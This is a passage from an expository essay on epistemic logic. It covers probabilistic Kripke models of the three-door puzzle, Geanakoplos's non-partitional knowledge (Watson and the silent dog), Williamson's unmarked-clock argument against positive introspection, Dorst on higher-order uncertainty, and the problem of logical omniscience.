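which lies between 0 and 1/2.

With the first two habits, your accessible set is the same, {(1,3), (2,3)}, and its worlds have the same labels and arrows. You therefore can't use any formula built from K to determine whether the odds are even or one to two, or what procedure led the host to open door 3.

Counting worlds doesn't help either. Before the host opens a door, the prize is behind door 1 in two of the four worlds, so treating the worlds as equally likely would make door 1 twice as likely as either of the others. If the worlds are weighted by probability instead, splitting world 1 into (1,2) and (1,3) only divides its probability between them.

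We get the three-world model by merging worlds too early. If the vocabulary mentions only the prize, (1,2) and (1,3) have the same label, and before the host acts they are bisimilar, because you can't rule out any world from either of them. Merging them at that point doesn't change what you know. Once he has opened a door, they are no longer bisimilar, because at (1,2) you know the prize isn't behind door 2, while at (1,3) it may be there for all you know.

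### Adding probabilities to a Kripke model

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, add probabilities to Kripke models by giving each agent a probability space at each world. In the simplest finite case, this is a function μ that gives every world a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability that agent a assigns to φ at w is then the sum of the weights of the worlds where φ is true:

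P_a(φ) = Σ μ_{a,w}(v), for all v with M, v ⊨ φ.

Formulas can combine the two notions, so a modeller can write that Bob knows that Alice gives p a probability of at least 1/2.

So far, nothing connects the weights to the arrows. One optional condition puts all the weight at w inside R_a(w). Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, defend it on the grounds that we would not expect an agent to give positive probability to worlds she considers impossible. Under this condition, whatever an agent knows has probability 1 for her. The converse can fail, because a world with weight 0 may still be accessible. If you give (1,2) no weight but haven't ruled it out, you are certain that the host will open door 3 if the prize is behind door 1, but you don't know it. A second optional condition gives an agent the same weights at every world she cannot rule out, so that she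 knows her own probabilities.

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, explain where the weights come from. Like Bolander in his model of the marble, they pair each old world with each event that could happen in it. They then multiply three numbers and rescale the results:

- the prior probability of the old world
- the probability that the event occurs in that world
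- the probability that this is the event the agent is observing

For (1,3), the first two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2, which gives 1/6. For (2,3), they are 1/3 and 1, which gives 1/3. (3,3) is impossible because the host never reveals the prize. The third number matters when an agent isn't sure what she is seeing. In one of their examples, someone watches a colleague read a letter from a funding agency and guesses from his smug look that it is an acceptance. Here the third number makes no difference, because you can see clearly which door the host opens.

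Adding probabilities need not change the rest of the model. Van Benthem and colleagues show that every ordinary update has a probabilistic counterpart that produces the same worlds and arrows once we delete the weights.

### When ruling out a world increases uncertainty

After door 3 opens, you have two accessible worlds with either of the first two habits, so Hartley's measure gives one bit of uncertainty in both cases. Shannon's entropy takes the weights into account:

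H = Σ μ(w) log₂(1/μ(w)).

Worlds with weight 0 contribute nothing. The logarithm is larger for less likely worlds, so it measures how surprising it would be to learn that w is the actual world. The entropy H is the average surprise, which is 1 bit at even odds and about 0.92 bits at odds of one to two.

Entropy, like counting, depends on how the worlds are labelled. If the host has no preference, the entropy of the four-world model starts at about 1.92 bits and falls by exactly one bit when he opens a door. If the labels record only where the prize is, entropy falls from about 1.58 bits to 0.92, a loss of two-thirds of a bit. The remaining third of a bit was uncertainty about which door he would open if the prize were behind door 1.

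In these examples, entropy falls when the host rules out worlds. It can also rise. Suppose you have lost your keys and give a probability of 0.98 to their being in your coat, 0.01 to the car and 0.01 to the office. Your entropy is

0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) + 2 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.16 bits.

You search the coat and the keys aren't there. The two remaining worlds are equally likely, so your entropy is now 1 bit, about six times what it was.

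Hartley's measure falls from 1.58 bits to 1. Your uncertainty has also gone down by the inclusion comparison from the coin box, as it always does when you only lose worlds. You now know that the keys aren't in the coat. But if someone asked you to guess where they are, you would be much less confident in your answer.

Inclusion holds if you still rule out everything you ruled out before, while entropy measures how evenly your probability is spread over the worlds that remain. Entropy rose here because you had been nearly certain of something false.

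Searching the coat was still a good way to reduce your entropy on average. You had a 98% chance of finding the keys, which would have left no uncertainty, and a 2% chance of ending up with 1 bit. The average is 0.02 bits, well below the 0.16 you started with. In general, the average entropy after an observation, weighted by the probability of each result, is never higher than the entropy before it.

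### When the smaller model is safe

Grünwald and Halpern call the three-world model a "naive" space and the four-world model a "sophisticated" one. In the naive space, you update by removing the worlds that conflict with what you learned and rescaling the weights of the rest. They ask when this gives the same probabilities for the prize as updating in the sophisticated space.

Under a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*, you learn from an observation only that one of the worlds it leaves open is actual. The condition is that, for each possible observation, the probability of making it is the same in every world with nonzero probability that it leaves open. If the probability differs between those worlds, you also learn something about which of them is actual from the fact that you made this observation and not another one.

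When the host opens door 3, worlds 1 and 2 remain possible. He is certain to open door 3 in world 2, so the condition requires him to be certain to open it in world 1 too. The same reasoning for door 2 requires him to be certain to open that door in world 1. He can't be certain to do both, so no habit of his makes the naive model right whichever door he opens. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, the naive model correctly gives even odds after he opens door 3. But if he opens door 2, it gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 even though the prize can't be there.

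Grünwald and Halpern prove that updating in the naive space is right for every assignment of probabilities if and only if no two possible observations overlap. Here the observations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which overlap in world 1. The muddy children's answers don't overlap, because each world determines what all three children will say.

Whether an announcement is safe can depend on what the speaker would otherwise have said. Suppose the two coins in the box are fair, and the speaker announces that they don't both show tails. If he was answering the question "Do both show tails?", the possible answers don't overlap, and a listener with no other information should give HH, HT and TH a probability of 1/3 each. But suppose he had decided to say either "They don't both show tails" or "They don't both show heads", choosing at random if both were true. He was then certain to say the first at HH,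 but had only an even chance of saying it at HT or TH. The probabilities are now 1/2 for HH and 1/4 for each of the others, although the listener has heard the same true sentence and has the same three accessible worlds.

Overlapping observations are sometimes harmless. In a drug trial, researchers might measure the change in blood pressure for patients who finish the treatment and learn nothing about those who drop out. "No data" is compatible with every result, so it overlaps with all the other observations. The researchers can still generalise from the patients who finish if dropping out is unrelated to how the drug affects a patient. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug affected patients who dropped out very differently from those who finished.

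The problem in each of these cases is what *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) calls "conditioning within the wrong sample space", not updating itself. In a Kripke model, the labels should therefore record how the evidence arose whenever the same facts could have led to different evidence.

### Doing without probabilities

The larger model needs information that the modeller may not have. The usual version of the puzzle leaves out how the host chooses between two empty doors. Sometimes it isn't even clear which worlds to include. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the case of Judy Benjamin, who is lost and radios her headquarters. Headquarters tells her that if she is in the Red half of the region, she is three times as likely to be in Headquarters Company's area as in Second Company's, and then the radio goes dead. To build the larger model, she would need to list everything headquarters might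 have said and when it would have said each thing. She almost certainly had no such list in mind before she called.

A modeller could fill the gap by treating the unknown options as equally likely. Halpern objects that this can imply far more than anyone knows. For example, if you have no idea whether a coin is biased, and you give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, independently of the others, you have to be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads.

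Another option is to leave some sets of worlds without a probability, as Fagin and Halpern allow. Perry's *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge* applies their logic to the three doors this way. Each place for the prize has probability 1/3, but the worlds (1,2) and (1,3) have no probabilities of their own. When door 3 opens, we can conclude only that the prize is behind door 1 with a probability from 0 to 1/2.

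*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, by De Cooman and Zaffalon, also considers every habit the host might have. Since the odds may be even, they conclude that you should remain undecided about switching, but be willing to switch for any payment, however small. This seems too cautious, because switching is better than staying under every habit except one, and no worse under that one. You therefore have a reason to switch even if nobody pays you.

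That argument fails if the host can also choose to open no door. He might open one only when your first choice was right, to lure you away from it, in which case the prize is certainly behind door 1. Or he might open one only when your first choice was wrong, in which case the prize is certainly behind door 2. If you know nothing about his habits, the probability of door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that this happens whenever no world makes the observation certain and you know nothing about how it arose. The original probabilities then make no difference, as long as they are above 0, and you can conclude only that the actual world is one of those compatible with the observation.

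This is the strongest case for plain accessibility. The accessible set contains everything you can justifiably conclude about the prize, and you would have to make up any particular odds. You know that the prize isn't behind door 3, whatever the host's habits are.

De Cooman and Zaffalon give a medical example with the same structure. One person in a hundred has a disease, and a test for it is always right, but a patient's result is missing. If results go missing only when they are positive, she certainly has the disease, and if they go missing only when they are negative, she certainly doesn't. A doctor who knows nothing about why results go missing can't rule out either possibility, and so has no basis for saying that she is 99% likely to be healthy. In practice, the doctor could probably find out how the laboratory loses results, and even a rough answer would be enough to put some weights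 back on the two worlds.

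## A silent dog and an unmarked clock: not knowing what one knows

A missing test result can be evidence, and so can a dog's silence. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Sherlock Holmes points out that the stable dog did nothing and infers that it knew the visitor. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, first circulated in 1989, Geanakoplos (2021) suggests that most people are more like Holmes's friend Dr Watson and often take no notice when nothing happens.

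Suppose the dog barks if a stranger comes and is silent otherwise. When it barks, Watson hears it and knows that a stranger came. When it is silent, he notices nothing and draws no conclusion. Let s stand for "a stranger came".

| World | Did a stranger come? | Watson cannot rule out | Holmes cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bark* | yes | *bark* | *bark* |
| *silence* | no | *bark*, *silence* | *silence* |

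At *silence*, Watson does not know s, because s is false there. But he cannot rule out *bark*, where he does know s. So he doesn't know that he doesn't know s, and negative introspection fails. Positive introspection holds, because his relation is transitive. The relation is not symmetric, since an arrow leads from *silence* to *bark* but none leads back.

Bob, when he misread the penny, and Sally, in Stalnaker's model, had accessible sets of the same form. They were unaware of their ignorance because they had false beliefs. Watson believes nothing false about the stranger and only fails to draw a conclusion.

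Holmes reasons that if a stranger had come, he would have heard the dog and would now know about the stranger. He doesn't know of any stranger, so he concludes that none came. In general, someone who reasons like this at w keeps only the worlds v for which R(v) = R(w), and the result is always a partition.

Geanakoplos lists other people with the same accessible sets as Watson. A gambler accepts news that his horse is winning but ignores news that it is losing. A mathematician who finds a proof knows the theorem is true, but if she finds none, she doesn't conclude that it is false.

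### When more information does harm

More information never makes the decisions of an agent with a partition worse on average, but it can make Watson's worse. Geanakoplos gives an example with three worlds, which we can retell with two dogs, one in the yard and one in the stable. At least one dog barks every night. Watson hears any dog that barks but doesn't notice when one is silent.

| World | Probability | Watson cannot rule out |
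|---|---|---|
| *yard* (only the yard dog barks) | 2/7 | *yard*, *both* |
| *both* | 3/7 | *both* |
| *stable* (only the stable dog barks) | 2/7 | *both*, *stable* |

Someone offers Watson a bet that pays him a pound if both dogs barked and costs him a pound if only one did. When only the yard dog barks, he still considers *yard* and *both* possible. He puts the odds at three to two that both barked, so he accepts. He accepts for the same reason when only the stable dog barks, and when both bark he is certain to win. He therefore bets every night and loses 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 of a pound on average. If he had slept through the barking, he would have given *both* a probability of only 3/7 and turned the bet down.

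With a single dog, he would never do worse than if he had slept. When the dog barks, he knows which world is actual and chooses accordingly. When it is silent, he can't rule anything out, so he makes the same choice he would have made asleep.

The problem with two dogs is that the sets {*yard*, *both*} and {*both*, *stable*} overlap although neither contains the other. Geanakoplos calls an agent's accessible sets *nested* if no two of them overlap in this way. He interprets nesting as an orderly memory, in which someone who remembers one report also remembers every report before it on a fixed list. He proves that an agent never does worse on average in any decision than she would with a less informative partition if and only if her relation is reflexive and transitive and her accessible sets are nested.

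### Bets between people who know different things

If two people start with the same probabilities and each has a partition, different information alone will not lead them to bet against each other, because each can treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such people cannot have common knowledge that they give different probabilities to the same event.

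The example of Watson and his two dogs shows how the result about betting can fail. Suppose Watson's opponent slept through the night and knows nothing about the barking. The opponent has a 4/7 chance of winning, so he too is willing to bet every night. Neither wants to withdraw, although each knows what the other will do. The opponent wins 1/7 of a pound on average, even though Watson always knows more.

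With one dog, Watson and the sleeper don't bet. Suppose the dog barks on half of all nights, and a bet would pay Watson one pound if it barked and cost him two if it didn't. If the sleeper always offered this bet, Watson would accept it only after hearing the dog, when he was certain to win. The sleeper can work this out, so he doesn't offer it. Geanakoplos proves that information is harmless under exactly the conditions that rule out such bets in general.

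Aumann's result still holds when agents make larger mistakes. Even with two dogs, Watson and the sleeper can't have common knowledge that they disagree about the probability of *both*. The sleeper always gives it 3/7, but Watson gives it 3/5 on some nights and 1 on others, so the sleeper never knows Watson's probability. According to Geanakoplos, Samet proved in 1987 that reflexive and transitive relations are enough for Aumann's result.

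### Would Watson reason like Holmes if he understood the model?

One objection to the model of Watson is that anyone who understood it would reason as Holmes does. Geanakoplos agrees that if Watson were aware of his errors, he would refine his accessible sets into a partition. Watson could even learn from his own behaviour. In the bet with one dog, he declines only when the dog is silent, so if he noticed himself declining, he could infer that no stranger had come.

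But understanding the model is not quite enough for Watson to finish Holmes's argument. He knows that if a stranger had come, he would know it, because s → K s is true at both worlds. He also needs to know that he does *not* know s, and in the model he does not know this. The objection therefore assumes that people can tell when they don't know something.

That assumption seems fair for Watson. If asked whether he knew that a stranger had come, he would say no, and could then work out the rest. The model describes him well only as long as the question doesn't occur to him. Bob, however, would say he knew that the penny showed heads even when he had misread it. Understanding the model would not help him, because he would apply it to the wrong world.

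Geanakoplos replies that he doesn't assume agents understand the model. They take their information at face value, and the modeller describes their mistakes from outside. He also shows that a modeller can always replace such an agent with one who has a partition but starts with the wrong probabilities. This second Watson distinguishes nights when he hears a bark from nights when he doesn't, but wrongly thinks a stranger may well have come on a quiet night. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but only the second implies that Watson knows what he doesn't know. Geanakoplos prefers the first because it explains where the wrong probabilities come from.

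### A clock with no marks

Watson could correct his mistake by thinking harder. Williamson (2014) describes an agent who already reasons perfectly and still doesn't know what she knows, because her eyesight is limited.

Clara is looking from some distance at a clock with one hand and no marks on its face. Williamson allows any number of positions for the hand, but suppose there are 60, numbered from 0 to 59. When the hand is at n, Clara can tell where it is only to within k positions, so

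R(n) = {n − k, …, n + k},

counting round the dial. Let k be 10. At 20 she cannot rule out any position from 10 to 30, and at 30 she cannot rule out any from 20 to 40. So 30 is accessible from 20, and 40 is accessible from 30, but 40 is not accessible from 20. Her relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

Let p stand for "the hand is between 10 and 30", including both ends. Clara knows p only when the hand is at 20, because every accessible set has 21 members and only R(20) fits inside that range. At 21, for example, she doesn't know p because she can't rule out 31. When the hand is at 20, she can't rule out 21, so she doesn't know that she knows p, and positive introspection fails.

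Negative introspection fails too. At 21, Clara doesn't know p, but she can't rule out 20, where she does know it. So at 21 she doesn't know that she doesn't know p.

She does know that she knows some weaker claims. At 20, she knows that she knows that the hand is between 0 and 40, because two arrows reach no further. Three arrows can reach any position on the dial, so she has no third level of knowledge about where the hand is. In the muddy children's cube, similar chains of arrows limited what the children knew about one another, but here all the arrows belong to one person.

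Clara never knows exactly what she knows about the hand's position, but she does know exactly how much she knows, because she always has 21 accessible worlds, or about 4.4 bits of uncertainty.

### Improbable knowledge

If all 60 positions have equal weight, Clara's evidence at 20 leaves 21 equally likely worlds. Since p is true in all of them, it has probability 1. She knows p in only one of them, so the probability that she knows p is 1/21, or about 5%. For any k that doesn't cover the whole dial, this probability is 1/(2k + 1).

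If we put more positions on the dial without changing Clara's eyesight, k increases and this probability approaches 0. With 600 positions, k would be 100 and the probability would be 1/201. Clara also knows that it is very unlikely that she knows p, because the probability is no higher at any other position.

When the hand is at 20, the sentence "the hand is between 10 and 30, but I don't know that it is" has a probability of 20/21 on her evidence. Yet it would be very odd for her to believe it. Williamson concludes that a high probability on someone's evidence is not always enough to justify a belief.

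This also affects which actions are rational. Suppose it is rational for Hamlet to do something if he knows p and irrational otherwise. Suppose also that he knows p, but his own evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson accepts that it is rational for Hamlet to act, even though Hamlet's evidence makes it almost certain that acting is irrational. If Hamlet fails to act, he has a good excuse for this but no justification.

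Williamson also applies the idea to a historian who has carefully checked many claims. She very probably knows any given claim, but she is very unlikely to know them all. Some philosophers would conclude that she can know every claim without knowing their conjunction, even if she has correctly deduced it. Williamson suggests that she may know the conjunction too, and that we are reluctant to say so because it is so unlikely that she does.

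Failures of positive introspection can also cost money. Another of Geanakoplos's examples has three equally likely worlds, a, b and c. At b the agent can rule out a, but at a and c she can't rule out anything. A bet costs her 2 at a or b and pays her 3 at c. She accepts it only at b, where she thinks she is as likely to gain 3 as to lose 2, so she loses whenever she bets. At b she knows that a is not actual, but she doesn't know that she knows this. If she did, she could infer that she was at b and turn the bet down.

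### The argument from limited discrimination

Clara's accessible sets were stipulated by fixing k, so a defender of positive introspection could choose different ones. Williamson argues that any plausible choice leads to the same problem. He assumes that if Clara can't tell neighbouring positions apart, she knows something at one position only if it is also true at the next.

Suppose the hand is at 20 and Clara knows that it isn't at 50.

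1. By positive introspection, she knows at 20 that she knows the hand isn't at 50.
2. Since whatever she knows at 20 is also true at 21, she would also know at 21 that the hand isn't at 50.
3. By the same reasoning, she would know this at 22, at 23 and so on, up to 50.
4. But at 50 the hand *is* at 50, so she can't know that it isn't.

To keep positive introspection, we would have to say either that Clara learns nothing by looking or that she can tell some neighbouring positions apart. The second answer may sound reasonable for 60 positions, but much less so for thousands.

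The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes an earlier version of the argument, about someone who feels freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson supports that version with a *safety* principle, on which someone knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. *Are We Luminous* defends the same step by combining safety with an empirical assumption about the dispositions that shape our beliefs. If that defense is right, whether people always know what they know depends partly on psychology.

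The model of Clara is unrealistic in some ways. For instance, she knows the exact limits of her eyesight. Williamson shows in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that the argument doesn't depend on these simplifications. Worlds can differ in more than the position of the hand, and Clara can be better at judging some angles than others. He assumes that if the hand and any such bias are turned together, the pattern of her knowledge stays the same, and that smaller turns are at least as hard to detect as larger ones. If she learns something about the hand but can't detect every small turn, her relation is not transitive, because a chain of undetectable turns leads to a position she has ruled out.

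### Defences of positive introspection

Hintikka defended positive introspection for a demanding kind of knowledge. Knowing p in this sense requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open that one didn't know p, further inquiry might reveal that one didn't, and that would be a reason to stop believing it. Clara's glance at a clock doesn't give her such evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka himself thought that philosophers and scientists should avoid such a strong concept because it would end inquiry.

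Other philosophers reject safety. Neta and Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking a glass of pure water next to a lottery winner, who would have poisoned the water if the ticket had lost. They say the drinker knows the water is pure, although the belief could easily have been false. The case is a counterexample only if the drinker does know this, and someone who thinks knowledge can't depend on so much luck will probably deny it.

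Greco and Stalnaker have both developed a third defence, which starts from how the clock looks to Clara. When conditions are normal, the clock's appearance carries information about the hand's position, and Clara knows that information. Suppose the hand appears to be at 20, and conditions count as normal as long as it is actually within 10 positions of 20. Clara then has the same accessible set wherever the hand is between 10 and 30, so she knows that she knows p.

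Williamson also has a model with appearances, in which Clara can know exactly where the hand *appears* to be. But the larger the error in the appearance, the less she knows about where the hand really is. If the hand appears at 20 and is there, she knows that it is within 10 positions of 20. If it appears at 20 but is really at 23, she knows only that it is within 13 positions of 20. The two approaches compare as follows.

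| Real position | Apparent position | What Clara knows if only normality matters | What Clara knows in Williamson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | between 10 and 30 | between 10 and 30 |
| 21 | 20 | between 10 and 30 | between 9 and 31 |
| 30 | 20 | between 10 and 30 | between 0 and 40 |

In Williamson's model, positive introspection fails in the top row, because Clara can't rule out the row below it, where she doesn't know p. The probability that she knows p is again 1/21. In the other two rows, her belief in p is still reasonable and true, but it isn't knowledge. Philosophers call such beliefs Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. The relation is not symmetric either. If the hand is at 40 but appears at 20, she can't rule out 20, but if it really is at 20, she can rule out 40.

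The disagreement is clearest in the bottom row. If only normality matters, Clara knows in that case that the hand isn't at 31, even though it is at 30 and she couldn't have seen the difference. Williamson thinks this credits her with too much knowledge. If an error of 10 could easily have happened when she made none, then an error of 11 could easily have happened when she was already off by 10. A defender of positive introspection has to say that Clara can know the hand is within the normal range even when it is at the edge of that range.

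Williamson also objects that this defence requires Clara to know her own state perfectly. By his symmetry argument, either the clock puts her in the same state wherever the hand is, and she learns nothing, or every position puts her in a different state, however close together the positions are, and she would have to know exactly which state she is in. He compares her state to blood pressure, which people can't tell just because it is inside them. The objection has some force against claims about real people, but less against models of ideal agents. His own model with appearances also grants Clara much the same self-knowledge.

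Das and Salow suggest that Clara can base her belief that she knows p on her knowledge of p. Such a belief cannot be false, so it should count as knowledge. Williamson replies that when we ask whether a belief could easily have been false, we should compare it with beliefs formed in a *similar* way. Similarity is not transitive, so many small turns of the clock hand can add up to a large difference in how she forms her belief.

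According to *Could KK Be OK?*, positive introspection holds as long as the context stays fixed, but can seem to fail when the context changes. For example, when we ask whether Clara knows that she knows p, we may start to take seriously possibilities that we ignored when we asked whether she knew p.

Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, argues that extra levels of knowledge are less valuable than they seem. Someone correctly counts 350 people in a lecture room, with a margin for error of 5. She knows that there are at most 355 people, but doesn't know that she knows it. A reliable oracle then tells her that she didn't miscount by 1 to 5, which removes the worlds with 345 to 349 or 351 to 355 people. Every chain of arrows from 350 to a number above 355 went through one of these worlds, so she now knows at every level that there are at most 355 people. But the oracle would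 have said the same if there had been 356, so it has given her no new support for that claim.

Salow suggests that this counts somewhat in favour of positive introspection. It certainly makes the number of levels a poor measure of how secure someone's knowledge is. But it doesn't show that people have all the levels, since the counter lacked them until the oracle spoke.

### Not knowing what one ought to think

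When the hand is at 20, Clara should be certain that it is between 10 and 30. But she should also think it very likely that she shouldn't be certain of this, because her evidence supports that certainty in only one of her 21 accessible worlds. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) studies this kind of doubt in general. Someone has *higher-order uncertainty* when she is uncertain what opinions she ought to have.

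In Dorst's models, each world w has its own probability function, P_w, which gives the opinions that the agent's evidence supports at w. A claim such as "I should be 70% confident of p" is therefore true at some worlds and false at others, so the agent can assign it a probability. Dorst does not impose Fagin and Halpern's optional condition that an agent has the same probability function at every world she can't rule out, because it would exclude uncertainty about such claims.

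In one of Dorst's examples, a pilot has worked out that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude. She then hears over the radio that she may be short of oxygen, which could have slightly impaired her reasoning. She should be either 70% or 60% confident that the altitude is safe, but she isn't sure which. Dorst models this with four worlds.

| Actual world | Is the altitude safe? | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Weight of d | Right confidence that it is safe |
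|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| b | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| c | no | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| d | no | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If a is the actual world, she should be 0.6 + 0.1 = 70% confident that the altitude is safe. But she should give only 0.6 + 0.15 = 75% probability to the worlds where 70% is the right confidence, and 25% to those where 60% is.

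The arrows can't show this uncertainty. Every world gives positive weight to all four worlds, so if we draw an arrow wherever the weight is positive, all four are accessible from each one. The result is a partition with a single group, so positive and negative introspection both hold. Only the weights change from world to world here, whereas in the clock the accessible sets change from one position to the next.

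Now suppose the pilot learns that 70% was the right level of confidence. This information rules out b and d, so her confidence rises from 70% to 0.6/0.75 = 80%. She was only 70% confident partly because she doubted her own reasoning, and now she has less reason to doubt it. So she can't follow the rule "if the right confidence is t, adopt t". Dorst discusses a better rule from Adam Elga, which is to adopt the opinion that her evidence would support once she had also learned what it supported.

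Dorst also argues that if higher-order uncertainty can be rational, it can also be rational to hold an opinion one thinks one probably shouldn't hold. Clara is an extreme case. At 20 she should be certain of p, but the right confidence in p averages only about 75% over her 21 accessible worlds.

Some philosophers think that rational people can never be uncertain about what they ought to think. Dorst calls this view *access internalism*. It says that if you should have a particular degree of confidence in something, you should be certain that you should have that degree. Part of its appeal is that it seems unfair to criticise someone for breaking a rule when she couldn't tell what the rule required.

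An internalist could say that the pilot is uncertain only about what an ideal reasoner would think. Given her limitations, she should match her confidence to her best estimate of the ideal reasoner's, and she knows what her own estimate is. Dorst replies that her actual estimate might be unreasonable, in which case she should change it instead of following it. She should match her confidence to the estimate she *ought* to have, and she may not be certain what that is.

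His main argument against access internalism concerns disagreement. Suppose two equally capable jurors have seen the same evidence, and one learns that the other is much more confident that the defendant is guilty. Most people would say she should become more confident too. The other juror has seen nothing that she hasn't, so his opinion can only be evidence about what their shared evidence supports. If she were already certain what it supported, his opinion would give her no reason to change her mind.

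## An unfactored number: truths that hold in every world

Clara's only weakness was her eyesight. Real people also have limited time and skill for reasoning, and a Kripke model does not represent these limits. Suppose a teacher asks Nina, a student who knows arithmetic, whether 8051 is prime. Nina doesn't know. But 8051 = 83 × 97, so it is composite in every consistent world, including all the worlds she cannot rule out. The model therefore implies that she already knows it is composite and has zero bits of uncertainty about the teacher's question.

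An agent in a Kripke model knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

### Why changing the arrows doesn't help

Two principles cause the problem. One is K, also called closure under known implication: an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. To prove it, suppose Kφ and K(φ → ψ) are true at w, and let v be any world in R(w). Then φ and φ → ψ are true at v, so ψ is true at v. This holds for every v in R(w), so Kψ is true at w.

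The other principle is that an agent knows whatever is true throughout the model. If φ is true at every world, it is true at every world in R(w), so Kφ is true at w. But she may not know everything that is true at w. Ann, for instance, didn't know that the coin showed heads.

Suppose ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ → ψ is true at every world, so every agent knows it, and any agent who knows φ also knows ψ.

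Neither proof assumes anything about R. Giving up symmetry or transitivity was enough to describe Watson and Clara, but it doesn't help us describe Nina. Removing arrows only shrinks the sets of worlds accessible to her, so she knows at least as much about arithmetic as before. Even if arrows lead from every world to every other, she knows everything that is true in all of them. *A Model for Knowledge* concludes that the possible-worlds approach itself seems to force both principles on us.

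A modeller can treat "8051 is prime" as a basic proposition, like "the coin shows heads", and add a world where it is true, but only by leaving out the facts Nina would use to work out the answer. The truth clauses allow the added world because they put no conditions on basic propositions. However, Nina knows that 80 × 97 = 7760, 3 × 97 = 291 and 7760 + 291 = 8051. She also knows that these three facts together imply that 83 × 97 = 8051, and that a number with two such factors isn't prime. Once the model includes this knowledge, closure implies that she knows 8051 isn't prime, so the added world is no longer accessible.

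*Knowing the Model* describes the same difficulty for someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic but not a theorem that nobody has proved yet. To represent this ignorance, a Kripke model would need a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false, but no consistent world like that exists. Nina's difficulty also isn't that she is unaware of the proposition, since she is thinking about it.

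### Information she has but cannot use

One response is to accept the result and read K differently. In *A Model for Knowledge*, "the agent knows φ" means that φ follows from the agent's information. The book notes that a muddy child who isn't very bright might "know" in this sense that his forehead is muddy and still be unable to say so, because he hasn't worked it out. Hintikka's original response in 1962 was similar. He wrote, in a passage that *Logic and Limits* quotes, that his results apply only to a world "in which everybody follows the consequences of what he knows".

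On this reading, Nina does know that 8051 is composite. She needs time to settle the question, but no further observations. But the model represents her in the same way as a classmate who has already found the factors. If the classmate tells her that 8051 = 83 × 97, this removes no worlds, so in the model she learns nothing. The reading suits the muddy children, because the puzzle stipulates that they reason perfectly, but it doesn't represent Nina's actual uncertainty.

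### Ignorance about a sentence

Stalnaker keeps all the worlds consistent and identifies a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. Only one proposition is then true in every world, and everyone knows it. He argues that Nina doesn't know that the *sentence* "8051 is composite" expresses this proposition. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* explains and defends the view.

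The sentence "8051 is composite" is false in some consistent worlds, because people could have used its words differently. For example, 8053 is prime, so the sentence is false in a world where people write "8051" for 8053. If Nina can't rule out such a world, an ordinary Kripke model can represent her ignorance. It can also represent what she learns from her classmate, whose remark removes that world.

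One objection is that Nina knows what "8051" means. Soysal's answer draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that mathematicians investigate whether sentences follow from axioms, and that someone can understand the axioms without knowing everything that follows from them. The University of Rochester's *Math is about words, actually* (2025) presents Soysal's position as the claim that pure mathematics conveys only information about language.

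Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, raises a version of Alonzo Church's objection about translation. A French student who wonders whether "8051 est premier" is true seems to be wondering about the same thing as Nina, yet on Stalnaker's account each is ignorant of a fact about a different sentence. Nuffer argues that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid this objection fails.

Soysal considers a different problem more pressing, which is that logical omniscience returns for facts about sentences. Suppose Nina knows that the axioms of arithmetic are true sentences, and that any sentence derivable from them by certain rules is also true. The sentence "8051 is composite" is necessarily derivable in this way, so it is derivable in all her accessible worlds, and she knows that it is. By closure, she then knows that the sentence is true.

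Stalnaker replies that a person can have several separate bodies of belief and use different ones for different tasks. Soysal illustrates this with an example from Elga and Rayo. Someone doing a crossword can't think of a six-letter English word ending in "mt", but would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is one. Similarly, Nina could soon confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051 if asked, but this doesn't help her when the question is whether 8051 is prime.

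However, Soysal doubts that every failure to draw a conclusion has this explanation. Nina could have all the relevant arithmetic in mind for a single task and still not see the answer. Soysal therefore also requires that someone who knows a mathematical truth have the computational ability to access the information. This seems to describe Nina correctly, but it gives up the truth clause for K, since something can now be true in all her accessible worlds without her knowing it.

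### What should count as a world?

Perhaps the mistake was to insist on consistent worlds. Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, distinguishes ways things *might have been* from ways things *might be*, for all someone knows. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so most philosophers hold that Hesperus could not have been a different object from Phosphorus. But if someone hasn't learned that the names refer to the same planet, then for all they know, Hesperus might be a different object. A model of knowledge should therefore use *scenarios*, Chalmers's term for maximally specific ways things might be.

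This leaves open which scenarios there are before anyone has learned anything. Chalmers, who has ideal reasoners in mind, mostly excludes any scenario that one could rule out by reasoning alone, however long it took. By that standard, there are scenarios where Hesperus isn't Phosphorus, since it takes astronomy to rule them out, but none where 8051 is prime.

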